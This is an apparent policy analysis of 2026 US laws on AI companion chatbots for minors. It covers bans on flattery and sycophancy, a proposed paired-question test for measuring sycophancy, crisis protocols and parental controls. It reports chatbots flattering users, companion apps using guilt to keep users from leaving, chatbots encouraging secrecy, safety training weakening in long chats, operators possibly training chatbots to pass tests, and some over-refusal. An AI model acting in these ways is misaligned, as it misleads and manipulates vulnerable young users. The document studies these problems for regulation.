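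That reasoning fits an age check for sexually explicit chatbots quite well, but it fits a ban on companion chatbots much less well, because most of what a companion tells a teenager is not obscene. A conversation about a bad day at school, for example, is speech that a teenager may ordinarily hear. A closer precedent for a companion ban is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

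Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, expects the government to have a strong chance against AI companies. He told Medill News Service that they have a "diluted" speech interest compared with social media companies, which have won on First Amendment grounds. The argument has some merit, since no person at the company chooses the words of a reply, but it addresses only the company's rights. Adults who have to show identification before using a chatbot can object on the basis of their own rights to speak and listen.

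The GUARD Act's drafters seem to expect strict scrutiny. The bill's findings use the language of that test, calling the protection of children from AI companions "a compelling governmental interest". Congress's declaration does not settle the matter, and the government would still have to show that milder measures would not work. In 2004 the Supreme Court kept a federal law on online pornography blocked partly because parental filters looked like a less restrictive alternative. Opponents of a companion ban could make the same argument about the child flag, and the government would reply that a voluntary flag misses children whose parents never set it.

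The government would also need better evidence of harm than it has now. In *Brown*, the Court dismissed California's research on violent games largely because it showed correlation, not causation. The surveys linking chatbot use to loneliness and distress have the same weakness.

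## Design duties on flattery, humanlike features and time spent

A state that wants to protect minors without banning them from chatbots can regulate how the chatbots behave. Washington, Colorado, California and New York enacted detailed rules of this kind in 2026. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes Washington's act and a similar one in Oregon as a "next generation" of regulation that extends to design and to techniques for keeping users engaged.

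Rules like these could do more than a notice because they change the conversation itself, but they are much harder to write. A legislature can set the timing of a reminder to the minute, but it has to define flattery in words rather than numbers. No court has yet interpreted the four states' wording.

### Four laws compared

| | Signed | Duties start | Chatbots covered | What the operator must do |
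|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S 9051-B | 28 October 2026 | January 2027 | Any that holds an ongoing conversation, unless it can discuss only a narrow subject | Not give minors any of 12 listed features |
| California, SB 1119 | 10 September 2026 | July 2027 | Those that can simulate a social relationship | Take "reasonable measures" against 14 listed behaviours, and apply fixed default settings |
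| Washington, HB 2225 | March 2026 | January 2027 | Those that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship | Take "reasonable measures" against manipulative techniques and sexual content |
| Colorado, HB 1263 | 29 May 2026 | January 2027 | Those that primarily simulate human conversation | Take technically feasible measures against simulated emotional dependence and sexual content, and give minors no rewards for chatting |

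New York's law is the broadest, although its title mentions only "AI companions". The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" to what a user writes or says, which describes ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. A research or customer service tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics.

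New York's law is also the strictest of the four. The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that it bans the listed features outright, while other states require reasonable measures. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a month to minors in New York, and 1,000 of them are flattering. Under California's law, the operator could defend itself by showing that it trained and tested the chatbot carefully. New York's text offers no such defence, and at the maximum penalty of $25,000 each, those replies would cost the operator $25 million.

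The operator would argue that the law bans "design features", not isolated sentences. That is reasonable, but the definition includes any feature that produces a banned output "at any point" in an interaction. How a court counts violations may matter more than the size of the penalty.

New York also makes the restricted chatbot the default. An operator may offer the listed features only after a permitted age check indicates that the user is not a minor, so adults who refuse the check get the restricted chatbot too. California lets operators choose between determining users' ages and giving everyone the children's protections.

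The four states enforce their rules differently:

- **New York** leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the January version of the bill, would have let injured users sue. It would also have presumed that a chatbot contributed to a user's self-harm if it had encouraged it. The Business Council objected to "unquantifiable litigation risk", and the enacted law contains neither provision.
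- **California** lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.
- **Washington** treats a violation as an unfair business practice under its consumer protection act, and injured users can sue, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.
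- **Colorado** imposes $1,000 per violation with no cap on the total, according to the advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026).

### What the laws say about flattery

The wording on flattery is short in every state that has any:

- New York bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user".
- California targets "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".
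- Washington targets "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use".

Colorado's official summary does not mention flattery. New York and California do not define it, and Washington does not specify how much praise is excessive.

On 10 August 2026, Ambrose quoted the California bill as banning "excessively sycophantic" responses. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026) records further amendments on 17 and 28 August, and the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026) drops that phrase and refers only to praise and flattery.

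In January, New York's bill prohibited outputs that put flattery or sycophancy "over the user's safety". The enacted version drops that comparison, so it bans harmless flattery too. Ambrose quotes the January wording without the phrase about safety, which makes the bill sound broader than it was then but about as broad as the enacted version.

Three replies to a 15-year-old show how much the wording matters. The first two respond to an essay the pupil shared, which has a good opening and a weak second half.

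- **Polite encouragement:** the chatbot thanks the pupil, praises the opening and suggests adding evidence to the second half.
- **False praise:** the chatbot calls the essay brilliant and tells the pupil not to change a word.
- **Validation:** the pupil is upset and plans to cut off all their friends. The chatbot replies that the plan makes sense and that the pupil knows best.

The entries below are interpretations, and a court could read the statutes differently. Outside New York, "covered" means that the operator must take measures to prevent the reply, not that a single such reply is automatically illegal.

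| | Polite encouragement | False praise | Validation of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Probably allowed | Banned | Banned as sycophancy, and perhaps as encouraging the pupil to self-isolate |
| California | Allowed | Covered | Unclear |
| Washington | Allowed | Covered only if "designed" to build attachment or prolong use | Covered only if "designed to promote isolation" |
| Colorado | Allowed | Apparently not covered | Probably covered |

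Even a polite reply such as "I think your opening is strong" could break New York's law, which separately bans outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions". The same praise worded as "The opening is strong" would not break it.

False praise is the easiest case to prove under New York's and California's rules, because a teacher can confirm that an essay did not deserve the chatbot's praise. Washington's rule also depends on the purpose of the praise, which a prosecutor can rarely prove from a chat log. Internal company records would be better evidence, such as results from an experiment in which the company found that more praise kept teenagers chatting longer.

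The reply about friends is probably the most dangerous of the three, though it contains no praise. California's list includes encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, but not isolating the child from friends. The operator would still have to reduce any foreseeable risk of severe psychological harm that its risk assessment identified. Colorado's law does require measures against isolating minors from "real-world supports", according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026).

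California's wording is therefore clearer, but it doesn't naturally cover chatbots that agree with users, which are mostly what research on delusions and bad personal advice is about. A chatbot can agree with someone without praising them. New York's "sycophancy" is vague, but it is the only term in the four laws that naturally covers agreement.

### Measuring sycophancy with paired questions

An official can judge a single reply by reading it, but judging whether an operator's measures are reasonable requires knowing how often the chatbot is sycophantic. Researchers already measure this by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion and counting how often the answer changes.

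Sharma and colleagues used this method in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the text. The assistants' comments on the same text were more positive when the user liked it and more negative when the user disliked it.

A regulator could adapt the test for minors as follows:

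1. Open accounts registered to minors, because the operator may give adults a different version.
2. Collect several hundred school essays that teachers have already graded as weak.
3. Submit each essay in a new conversation without comment, then in another with a line saying that the pupil thinks it is excellent.
4. Have graders who cannot see the pupil's comment record whether the chatbot called the essay good or weak.
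5. Submit the essays without comment a second time. Chatbots vary their answers at random, and this shows how many verdicts change for no reason.

Suppose the chatbot rates 400 of 500 weak essays as weak when the pupil offers no opinion. When the pupil claims to be proud of them, it changes its rating to "good" on 120 of those 400, or 30%. When the pupil repeats the question without an opinion, it does so on 20, or 5%. The pupil's opinion then accounts for about 25 of the 30 percentage points.

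None of the four laws sets a maximum rate. A regulator that set one would need a large sample to enforce a tight limit. A measured rate of 6% on 400 essays is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 8%, so it would not prove that a chatbot had exceeded a 5% limit. Telling 6% from 5% would take about 2,200 essays.

### What the paired test misses

A chatbot that called every essay brilliant would get a perfect score on the paired comparison, because its verdict would never change. In the example, the comparison does not count the 100 weak essays that the chatbot called good before the pupil had expressed any opinion. The regulator therefore also has to compare the chatbot's verdicts with the teachers' grades.

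The test works poorly for personal advice. Testers can't ask neutrally about a plan to cut off one's friends, because the plan is itself the user's opinion, and there is no known correct answer to compare the response with. They could instead describe the same quarrel from each side in separate conversations. If the chatbot tells both people that they are entirely right, it has told at least one of them what they wanted to hear. But a chatbot that refuses to take sides would pass this version even if its advice was useless.

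A chatbot is sometimes right to change its verdict. A pupil who mentions that an essay is for a beginners' class has given it relevant information, so people testing for flattery must add only an opinion to the prompt.

Tests that use only new conversations also miss the effects of persistence and memory. Anthropic found twice as much sycophancy when users pushed back against Claude as when they did not, so a regulator should include scripts in which the pupil objects to the first answer. It should also keep its questions secret and replace them regularly, or operators could train their chatbots to pass.

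### Simulated feelings, secrecy and memory

All four states restrict chatbots that act as if they had feelings or a bond with a child. California's operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human", expressing romantic interest, or claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship. The behaviors Washington restricts include imitating a romantic partner. According to Colorado House Democrats, operators in their state must prevent chatbots from creating emotional dependence through false claims to be human, romantic conversations or role-play with a minor.

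New York's bans go much further. They cover any suggestion that the chatbot is a "real or fictional" character who is human, alive or capable of human emotion, so a chatbot that answers a history question in the voice of Julius Caesar would seem to break the law. A chatbot that calls itself the pupil's tutor might also break it, because the law bans implying a professional relationship or the role of an authority figure. The law also bans unprompted questions about the child's feelings.

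None of this resembles the conduct in the lawsuits, and ABC News quotes Gluck asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". New York's legislators may have preferred an overly broad rule to one that companies could evade with a new kind of character. But a cautious operator may respond by removing harmless features that children enjoy and learn from.

The rules on secrecy are easier to defend. New York bans chatbots from encouraging users to keep conversations secret or to avoid help from professionals or "appropriate adults". The Washington State Legislature targets chatbots that encourage minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults. California's list includes encouraging a child to hide their use of the chatbot or get around parental controls. Testers can check all of these rules by asking the chatbot whether to tell a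 parent about something.

A gay teenager with a hostile father may have good reason to delay coming out to him, and a chatbot that agreed could conflict with the wording of Washington's law. Under California's law, at least, the list does not prevent a chatbot from giving age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances.

New York also limits chatbots' memory of minors, because memory can slant a chatbot's answers towards what it has stored about the user. A chatbot may not use what a minor has disclosed about their health, well-being or personal life if the information is more than 12 hours old or comes from an earlier session. The law has no exception for safety, so read literally, it would stop a chatbot from considering on Tuesday the suicidal thoughts that a child described on Monday.

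California avoids that problem. Operators there must turn memory off by default for children, but the definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe. Children aged 16 and over can also reopen old conversations, as long as the operator does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile.

### Rewards, goodbyes and time limits

Companies can also keep children chatting by rewarding them. Ambrose opposes most of these laws but accepts that some rewards exploit children who cannot see the manipulation. Ambrose gives the example of a chatbot that unlocks prizes after a certain amount of conversation. A child might stay up late to earn one.

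Ambrose, citing an April version of Colorado's bill, describes its ban as covering rewards given "at unpredictable intervals", as slot machines do. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law does not mention this limit. California and Washington instead target chatbots that ask for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them.

A chatbot can also pressure users to stay when they try to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues collected 1,200 replies to users' goodbyes from six popular companion apps. About 40% used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting that they were about to miss something, or carrying on as if they had not said goodbye. One app, Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a company can run a companion app without them.

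The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 US adults. After saying goodbye, people exposed to some of the tactics wrote up to 14 times as many messages as people who received a neutral farewell. They stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and the more coercive messages made them more inclined to abandon the app. The experiments measured a few extra messages from adults, so they do not show that such farewells make anyone dependent, and children may react differently.

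Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete an account. A chatbot that mentions a photo it would like to show the user before they go simulates none of those feelings, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the state's separate rule against statements "designed to discourage taking breaks", which again requires proof of purpose. California's version of that rule does not mention design, so it may be easier to enforce against such appeals to curiosity.

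This part of the law would be cheap to check. Testers can say goodbye a few hundred times and read what comes back.

Of the four states, only California has design rules that directly limit time spent. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and receives no push notifications. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

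The limits would affect heavy users most. A teenager who chats for 40 minutes every night would never reach them, and the two-hour daily limit allows 730 hours a year with one operator. The daily limit also applies to each operator separately, so a child who runs out of time can open another company's chatbot. If ChatGPT falls under California's definition, using it for homework would count towards the daily limit, and a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account could not extend it.

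Ambrose calls government time limits a blunt tool that undermines parents' authority. That objection is weak against California's law, which lets parents change the limits, but it has some force for families in which nobody sets up the parent's account. Ambrose also expects children to evade the limits with second accounts, which is likely. Ambrose expects First Amendment lawsuits too, because the limits restrict access to speech. A state defending them would have little evidence to offer, since nobody has shown that a two-hour limit makes young people less dependent on chatbots.

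### The case against regulating sycophancy

Ambrose argues that lawmakers are scapegoating sycophancy the way critics of social media scapegoated algorithms. Ambrose adds to the complaints that the term is vague and subjective and that users like affirmation, arguing that a ban could restrict more than it needs to because not every model or reply is sycophantic.

The complaint about vagueness is strongest against New York, which attaches a $25,000 penalty to two undefined words. An operator that cannot tell encouragement from flattery has good reason to make its chatbot cold towards every minor, including the lonely ones who most need encouragement. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) raised a similar objection to Washington's bill and asked for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features.

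New York's attorney general can fix this by issuing rules under the law. The office helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), so it should have a clear idea of what the words mean. It could specify, for example, that a chatbot breaks the law if its assessment of a pupil's work regularly changes with the pupil's own opinion of it.

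Counting how often a chatbot's verdict changes would also answer much of the complaint about subjectivity, since people disagree about whether a reply is too warm. Assessing advice about friends and family would still require judgement, so a regulator might do best to start with factual questions and schoolwork, where it can prove its case.

Ambrose compares chatbot users' preferences with those of Meta's users. In 2023, Meta let people replace its algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found that many preferred the algorithm. That preference doesn't show that the algorithm is good for them, and in the flattery experiments people chose partly because they mistakenly believed the chatbot was being objective. The argument from preference is even weaker for minors, because lawmakers rarely treat a child's enjoyment of a product as a reason to leave it unregulated.

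Ambrose would prefer companies to let parents restrict sycophantic language. A company can only build that setting if it can recognise sycophancy, so the concept cannot be quite as unworkable as Ambrose suggests. A legal ban does need a more precise definition than a parental setting, because a setting is useful even if it removes only 80% of flattery, while a company that removes 80% of what the law bans is still breaking the law.

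### User settings and a less humanlike default

Some companies already offer such choices. ChatGPT users can pick a "candid" personality that gives plain-spoken answers. This approach respects people's preferences and raises few constitutional problems. But more than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison preferred the sycophantic chatbot. If the setting is optional, people who like flattery will mostly keep it, and they are presumably most at risk.

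The default setting therefore matters more than the range of options. A state could require chatbots to be plain-spoken with minors by default and let a parent change that setting, as California does with memory and time limits.

A more radical default would make the chatbot sound less like a person. The January version of New York's bill would have banned chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me" with minors, but the legislature dropped the idea. In Washington State, an advocate argued in The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* that first-person language constantly implies that the chatbot is a person, and asked the state to restrict it for adults as well.

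There is little evidence to support banning chatbots from calling themselves "I". In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 US adults use a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants rated the chatbot's information as more accurate when it said "I" in only one of the contexts tested. Adding a voice to the text made the chatbot seem more human and more accurate overall. A state that wants less humanlike chatbots might do better to restrict voices first.

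A pronoun ban would also do nothing about flattery by itself, since "This essay is brilliant" contains no pronoun.

### A duty of loyalty

A legislature could impose a duty of loyalty instead of listing forbidden behaviours. The duty would forbid a company to serve its own interests against those of the user. Lawyers and trustees already owe such duties to the people who rely on them. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the US law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed one for companies that hold personal data, and the same reasoning applies to chatbots that people confide in.

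Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on teenagers. The more flattering version keeps them online 10% longer, but more of them report quarrelling with their friends. If the company releases that version to gain the extra time, it has put its interests above theirs. A court could reach that conclusion without defining flattery, and the duty would also cover techniques that legislators had not thought of.

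Such a case is hard to prove because it depends on what the company knew and why it acted. A company could avoid creating evidence against itself by not running the test. The duty would also not cover honest mistakes. A duty of care handles those better because it requires reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, whatever the company's motive.

Ambrose calls both duties vague and predicts that they would lead to frivolous lawsuits and make companies block helpful material on mental health or sexuality to protect themselves. Companies would have more reason to block such material under a duty of care, because any harmful conversation might lead to a claim. A company has no obvious conflict of interest when its chatbot explains eating disorders accurately. But courts would still have to decide what a teenager's interests are when the teenager, the parents and a psychologist disagree.

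An earlier version of California's SB 1119 would have required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors. The enacted law instead requires them to assess the risks and take reasonable steps against those they find. New York's list includes a ban on outputs that put user engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety guardrails, which is similar to the duty of loyalty but narrower.

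### Chatbot toys

A less humanlike default makes little sense for a talking teddy bear, and some legislators would rather keep chatbots out of toys for now. New York lawmakers voted for a five-year moratorium on AI toys while a task force examines how they affect children's development, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. California's SB 867 proposed a four-year pause. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund found that Kumma, a bear running on an OpenAI model, discussed sexual subjects and told testers where to find dangerous household objects. OpenAI then cut off the maker's access. Toys also reach children too young to read a notice or understand that a friendly voice comes from software. Researchers cannot learn much about toys that nobody may sell, so New York's task force would need to arrange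 supervised trials or study toys sold elsewhere.

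## Crisis protocols and parental controls

Design rules try to keep conversations from becoming dangerous. A crisis protocol sets out what the operator does when one becomes dangerous anyway. A full protocol has six steps, and each can fail:

1. **Detection.** Software scans messages for signs of suicidal intent. It does best with plain statements. It can miss someone who only hints, and it can flag a pupil who is writing about *Romeo and Juliet*.
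2. **A changed reply.** The chatbot drops any role-play, responds with concern and withholds dangerous information. If it turns stiff and repetitive, the user may just stop mentioning suicide.
3. **A helpline.** The chatbot gives the number of a crisis service, but the user still has to make contact.
4. **A pause.** Ending the chat stops the model from making things worse. It also leaves someone alone at a very bad moment, and they can open another app.
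5. **An alert.** The company tells a parent or the emergency services. It has to know who the parent is, or where the user is, and the parent may be asleep or part of the problem.
6. **A record.** The company logs what it detected and what it did. Nobody can check the other steps without this log, but it is also a very sensitive file.

Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with over 90% confidence, and that the company never ended a session or alerted his parents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. If both accounts are right, the software repeatedly detected the danger, but the company alerted nobody who could have checked on him in person.

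### How chatbots answer suicidal users

Chatbots handle the clearest questions about suicide fairly well but have trouble with those in between. In a study published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND wrote 30 questions about suicide, had 13 clinicians rate how risky each would be to answer, and put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions directly and never answered the most dangerous ones. In the second-highest risk group, ChatGPT answered 78% of questions directly, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini was more cautious, but it also often declined harmless questions, such as requests for statistics.

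Companion products did much worse in a test of 25 chatbots that Ryan Brewster and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* the same year. The researchers posed as teenagers with urgent problems, including suicidal thoughts. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately 83% of the time, compared with 22% for companion chatbots.

Both studies used short exchanges, which are easier for safeguards to handle. In August 2025, on the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules.

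Later models improved, mostly in long conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic published the percentages of appropriate responses for two generations of Claude.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| A conversation over several turns | 56% | 86% |

A regulator who tested only single messages would have found almost no difference between these models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. It said the updated model was over 95% reliable in long conversations. The company had also begun sending sensitive conversations to slower models that reason before they reply.

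Each company wrote and graded its own test, so the scores don't show which chatbot is safer. In the 2026 tests by Moore and colleagues, chatbots still discouraged self-harm less often after a long conversation.

### California's protocol and its annual count

According to the text on LegiScan, California's SB 243 prohibits an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users of any age unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the protocol's details online. The law does not require the operator to pause the chat or alert anyone.

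From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, without any information about individual users. The office posts the data on its website. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the law does not define.

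The referral count will be hard to interpret. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine alone would have added more than 100 to it. A high count could mean that many users are in distress, that the detector is oversensitive, or that a small group of people see the same message every night, while a very low count could mean that the software missed most crises. The count would be much more informative alongside the number of different users referred, the total number of users, and the share of crises that the software missed in an independent test, none of which SB 243 requires companies to report.

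### When California requires an alert

SB 1119 keeps that protocol and adds a stronger one for children from July 2027. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, applies when an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child. The operator must then do at least one of two things:

- notify the parent as soon as practicable, if the parent's account is linked to the child's and the notice would not put the child at risk of serious harm, and tell the child that it is doing so
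- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent.

An operator can therefore comply without alerting a parent in time to prevent an injury. It has to tell a parent, where practicable, only if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. It must keep the relevant records for at least three years in such a case, or if it has sent a parent an alert, but apparently not if it has only connected the child to a helpline. That gives a company worried about lawsuits a reason to prefer the helpline.

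An earlier version of the law was stricter, requiring notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of a "substantial risk" that the child might suffer a covered harm, according to the California Legislature. The enacted law counts financial harm and serious invasions of privacy as covered harms. If the earlier version used a similar definition, parents could have received urgent messages about a child's spending.

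Several federal bills would also require alerts. One is the SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

| Measure | What triggers it | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (in force) | Any user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer the user to a crisis service |
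| SB 1119 (from July 2027) | Credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child | Alert a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline |
| CHAT Act 2.0 (proposed) | A minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Alert the parent |
| SAFE KIDS Act (proposed) | A minor is at risk of imminent harm | Offer crisis resources and promptly alert the parent |

### Missed crises and false alarms

How early an alert should go out depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose a service has a million teenage users a week, and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning, the rate OpenAI estimated for its users of all ages. Its software catches 90% of those 1,500 teenagers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

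- real crises flagged: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350
- real crises missed: 150
- false alarms: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

Nearly nine in ten flags are false, even though the software correctly leaves unflagged 99% of the teenagers who are not in danger. False flags hardly matter if the chatbot only mentions a helpline, but they matter a lot if each one sends a frightening message to a parent, and even more if it sends police to the house.

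Staff can check the flags before the service alerts parents. If they spend ten minutes on each, the service needs about 47 full-time reviewers. If they dismiss 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the real crises, parents receive about 1,700 alerts a week, of which 71% are correct. But the service then misses 285 teenagers in crisis instead of 150, and staff have read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 who were in no danger. Review also takes time, which someone in immediate danger may not have.

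Each step in a crisis protocol should have its own threshold. A vague remark is enough reason to mention a helpline, but alerting a parent should require stronger evidence. California's two laws roughly follow this pattern. The CHAT Act 2.0 would require that parents be alerted at the lower threshold, so many would be notified about a single bleak remark their child typed after a bad day.

### Whether teenagers will keep confiding

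These figures assume that teenagers will keep writing the same things once they know a parent may find out, but some won't. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In a 1997 experiment by Carol Ford and colleagues, 562 Californian high-school students listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. Among those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 46.5% said they would be willing to discuss sensitive subjects such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no mention of it. The shares willing to come back were 67% and 53%.

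Those percentages come from an imagined appointment and can't be assumed to apply to chatbots, though the direction is probably the same. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice had told no one, so privacy may be a large part of the appeal.

Teenagers who stop confiding in a chatbot to avoid parental alerts also miss its helpline message. Suppose 100 suicidal teenagers have accounts linked to a parent's, and the software detects 90 of them. If 20 of the 100 decide to keep quiet or move to an app with no alerts, the software detects only 72. Alerts would still be worthwhile if telling a parent helps much more than a helpline message does. It may well, since a parent can sit with a child and remove dangerous things from the house. Nobody has measured either effect for chatbots.

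SB 1119 requires operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. This will deter some of them from confiding, but secret monitoring would be worse, because a teenager who discovered it during a crisis would have little reason to trust the chatbot or the parent again. A promise that the company will contact parents only when a life seems to be in danger would probably deter fewer teenagers than a vague one.

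### What companies offer parents, and how few may use it

An alert to a parent also requires a linked account. The main companies had built some version of this before the law required it, and their tools differ in how much a parent can see:

- **OpenAI** introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation. The parent can then set quiet hours and turn off memory, voice or image generation, but cannot read conversations. If software and human reviewers find signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The teenager can unlink the accounts, in which case OpenAI tells the parent.
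- **Meta** announced controls in October 2025 that let parents switch off chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the topics their teenagers discuss. Parents could not switch off its general assistant. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it prepared a new version.
- **Character.AI** introduced a weekly email to parents in March 2025. It lists the time a teenager spends on the service and the characters they talk to most, without the content of the chats. The teenager has to add the parent's address. Since the company ended open-ended chat for minors that November, the email covers a much more limited product.

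Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* tested OpenAI's parental controls soon after they appeared and got around them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. An alert about a staged conversation on self-harm took about a day to arrive. OpenAI may have sped up these alerts since, but a day is far too long for an emergency.

The bigger weakness is that most families may never link accounts. Few figures exist for chatbots, but uptake on social media is low. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. *The Washington Post* reported the same month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022, and that few of their parents had changed any settings.

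If chatbot parental controls are adopted at five times the rate of Snapchat's, one teenager in ten will have an account linked to a parent's. The company could then alert the parents of about 135 of the 1,350 teenagers whom the software correctly flagged in the example above. The number could be lower, because teenagers who are hiding a crisis from their parents have good reason to refuse an invitation to link accounts.

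SB 1119 requires operators to promote their parental controls through reminders and tutorials, which may help a little. Its default limits on memory and session length should matter more, because they protect children whose parents never open the settings.

### The CHATBOT Act

A federal bill would go further and bring a parent into the process before a minor can open an account. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the bill, U.S. Congress' *CHATBOT Act* (2026), on 28 April with Senators Curtis and Schiff. As introduced, it has different rules for two age groups:

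- **Under 13:** a child may use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent controls.
- **13 to 17:** the operator must notify a parent and get verifiable consent before the teenager can open an account. It must also offer the parent a family account. If the parent consents but declines the family account, the operator fixes a list of settings at their most protective level.

A parent with a family account can limit time on the chatbot and turn off rewards, notifications, purchases and unprompted messages. The parent also decides how long, or for how many messages, the chatbot may use what the child has told it before deleting that information from its memory. Operators must offer several preset levels that trade protection against usefulness.

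The most contested power would give parents access to "a full record of the conversations and activity" of their child, with tools to analyse it "at scale". Parents would also get alerts when the child tried to get around the controls. None of the company tools described above shows parents that much.

The bill's original wording has some gaps. The consent rule for teenagers applies when they create an account, so it seems not to cover a chatbot that works without one. The bill covers services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot, which includes ChatGPT but arguably not an assistant inside Instagram. An operator must fix certain settings for a teenager without a family account. These include a time limit, but the bill does not say how many minutes the most protective limit allows. They don't include the limit on memory.

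The original bill also had no crisis protocol. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 5 August. Cruz said in the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* that the amended bill would require companies to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and to notify the parent if the minor had a family account. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from facilitating suicidal thoughts. The bill still needs a vote in the full Senate, and Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that its prospects in the House are uncertain. Both this bill and the GUARD Act will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January.

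At the same session, senators argued over how long a chatbot should keep information about a child. The committee's version of a separate bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, sets a default limit of 30 days that parents can extend, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Cruz wanted parents to be able to choose longer memory because it helps with tasks such as learning a language. Senator Edward Markey, the bill's sponsor, warned against letting chatbots permanently store what minors disclose.

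### The case for family accounts and the case against

The sponsors of the CHATBOT Act argue that parents, not technology companies, should decide how children use chatbots. The bill's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and the American Counseling Association, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Ambrose, who opposes most chatbot legislation, calls the bill flawed but right to emphasise parents. Low take-up of voluntary controls also supports the sponsors' case, because a consent rule makes parents take a decision that most would otherwise never make.

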